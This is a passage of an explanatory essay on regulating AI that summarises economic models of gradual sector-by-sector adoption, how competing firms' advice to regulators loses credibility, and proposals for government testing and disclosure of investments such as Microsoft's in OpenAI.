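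In one model, the best policy is to start with the sectors where the harm would be smallest and add others as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. The faster-improving technology spreads more slowly because the damage it could do grows with its power, and because a short delay loses little when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

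Companies in this model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the harm it causes. The government can tax its use in each sector or, if it lacks the information to do so, bar the sectors with the most potential for harm from adopting it until a set date. A single tax for every sector slows adoption but cannot improve the order in which sectors adopt.

The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the chance of disaster by doubling an estimate from a survey of AI experts, and they stress how uncertain the other values are. They also assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. This assumption matters because people would learn less from a slower rollout if they learn mainly from use. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small experiments over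 a pause so that people can discover harms while they can still limit the damage.

Acemoglu and Lensman leave market structure out of their model and defer it to later research. But delays can strongly affect it. A rule that kept AI out of medicine or law for ten years would hurt start-ups that serve only those sectors, while large developers could earn money elsewhere. Approval delays for engineered crops similarly hurt small seed developers. A government that slows adoption for safety may therefore end up with fewer firms.

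### What firms will tell a regulator

The case for waiting assumes that regulators learn over time. Much of what they learn about a new technology comes from the companies developing it, and Callander and Li (2024) find in *Regulating an Innovative Industry* that competition can make this information less useful.

In one model, a regulator decides whether to approve an innovation that could replace an existing product. The firms know how good the innovation is, but the regulator does not. New firms earn nothing unless the regulator approves it, so they recommend approval whenever they expect to win the new market, even if the innovation is harmful. The regulator therefore learns little from them. The established firm has something to lose from a bad innovation, so its advice is more believable. But it recommends approval only if it expects to win the new market itself.

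When more firms compete, the innovation is likely to be better, but the regulator is less likely to hear a believable recommendation. If every firm has an equal chance of developing the best product, the established firm will win half the time against one rival and a tenth of the time against nine. A regulator who mainly wants to avoid harm ends up approving almost nothing. Callander and Li's example is FM radio in the 1930s. RCA, the leading radio company, told the FCC that FM would interfere with AM stations and television. The FCC restricted FM, which came into wide use more than a decade late.

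The model fits frontier AI only partly, because AI has several leading developers and no regulator that must approve each AI model. It still suggests that regulators should be careful about relying on what developers say, whether they ask for rules or oppose them. A regulator that waits for a dominant firm to emerge might get more believable advice, but by then it would have less control over the market.

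Callander and Li limit their result to cases where firms can offer only their word, not hard evidence, and where regulators cannot run small trials. This strengthens Winter and Bullock's case for government testing, since regulators can use a test result without trusting the developer.

The hard evidence on market structure is in contracts and accounts, which regulators often have to demand. According to Caffarra, Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023 without having to file a merger notice. The Federal Trade Commission later used its legal powers to demand information about that investment and about Google's and Amazon's investments in Anthropic. Caffarra wants regular disclosure of all such partnerships, so that regulators can follow how much influence the investors have. A disclosure rule would cost the companies little and would be easy to repeal.
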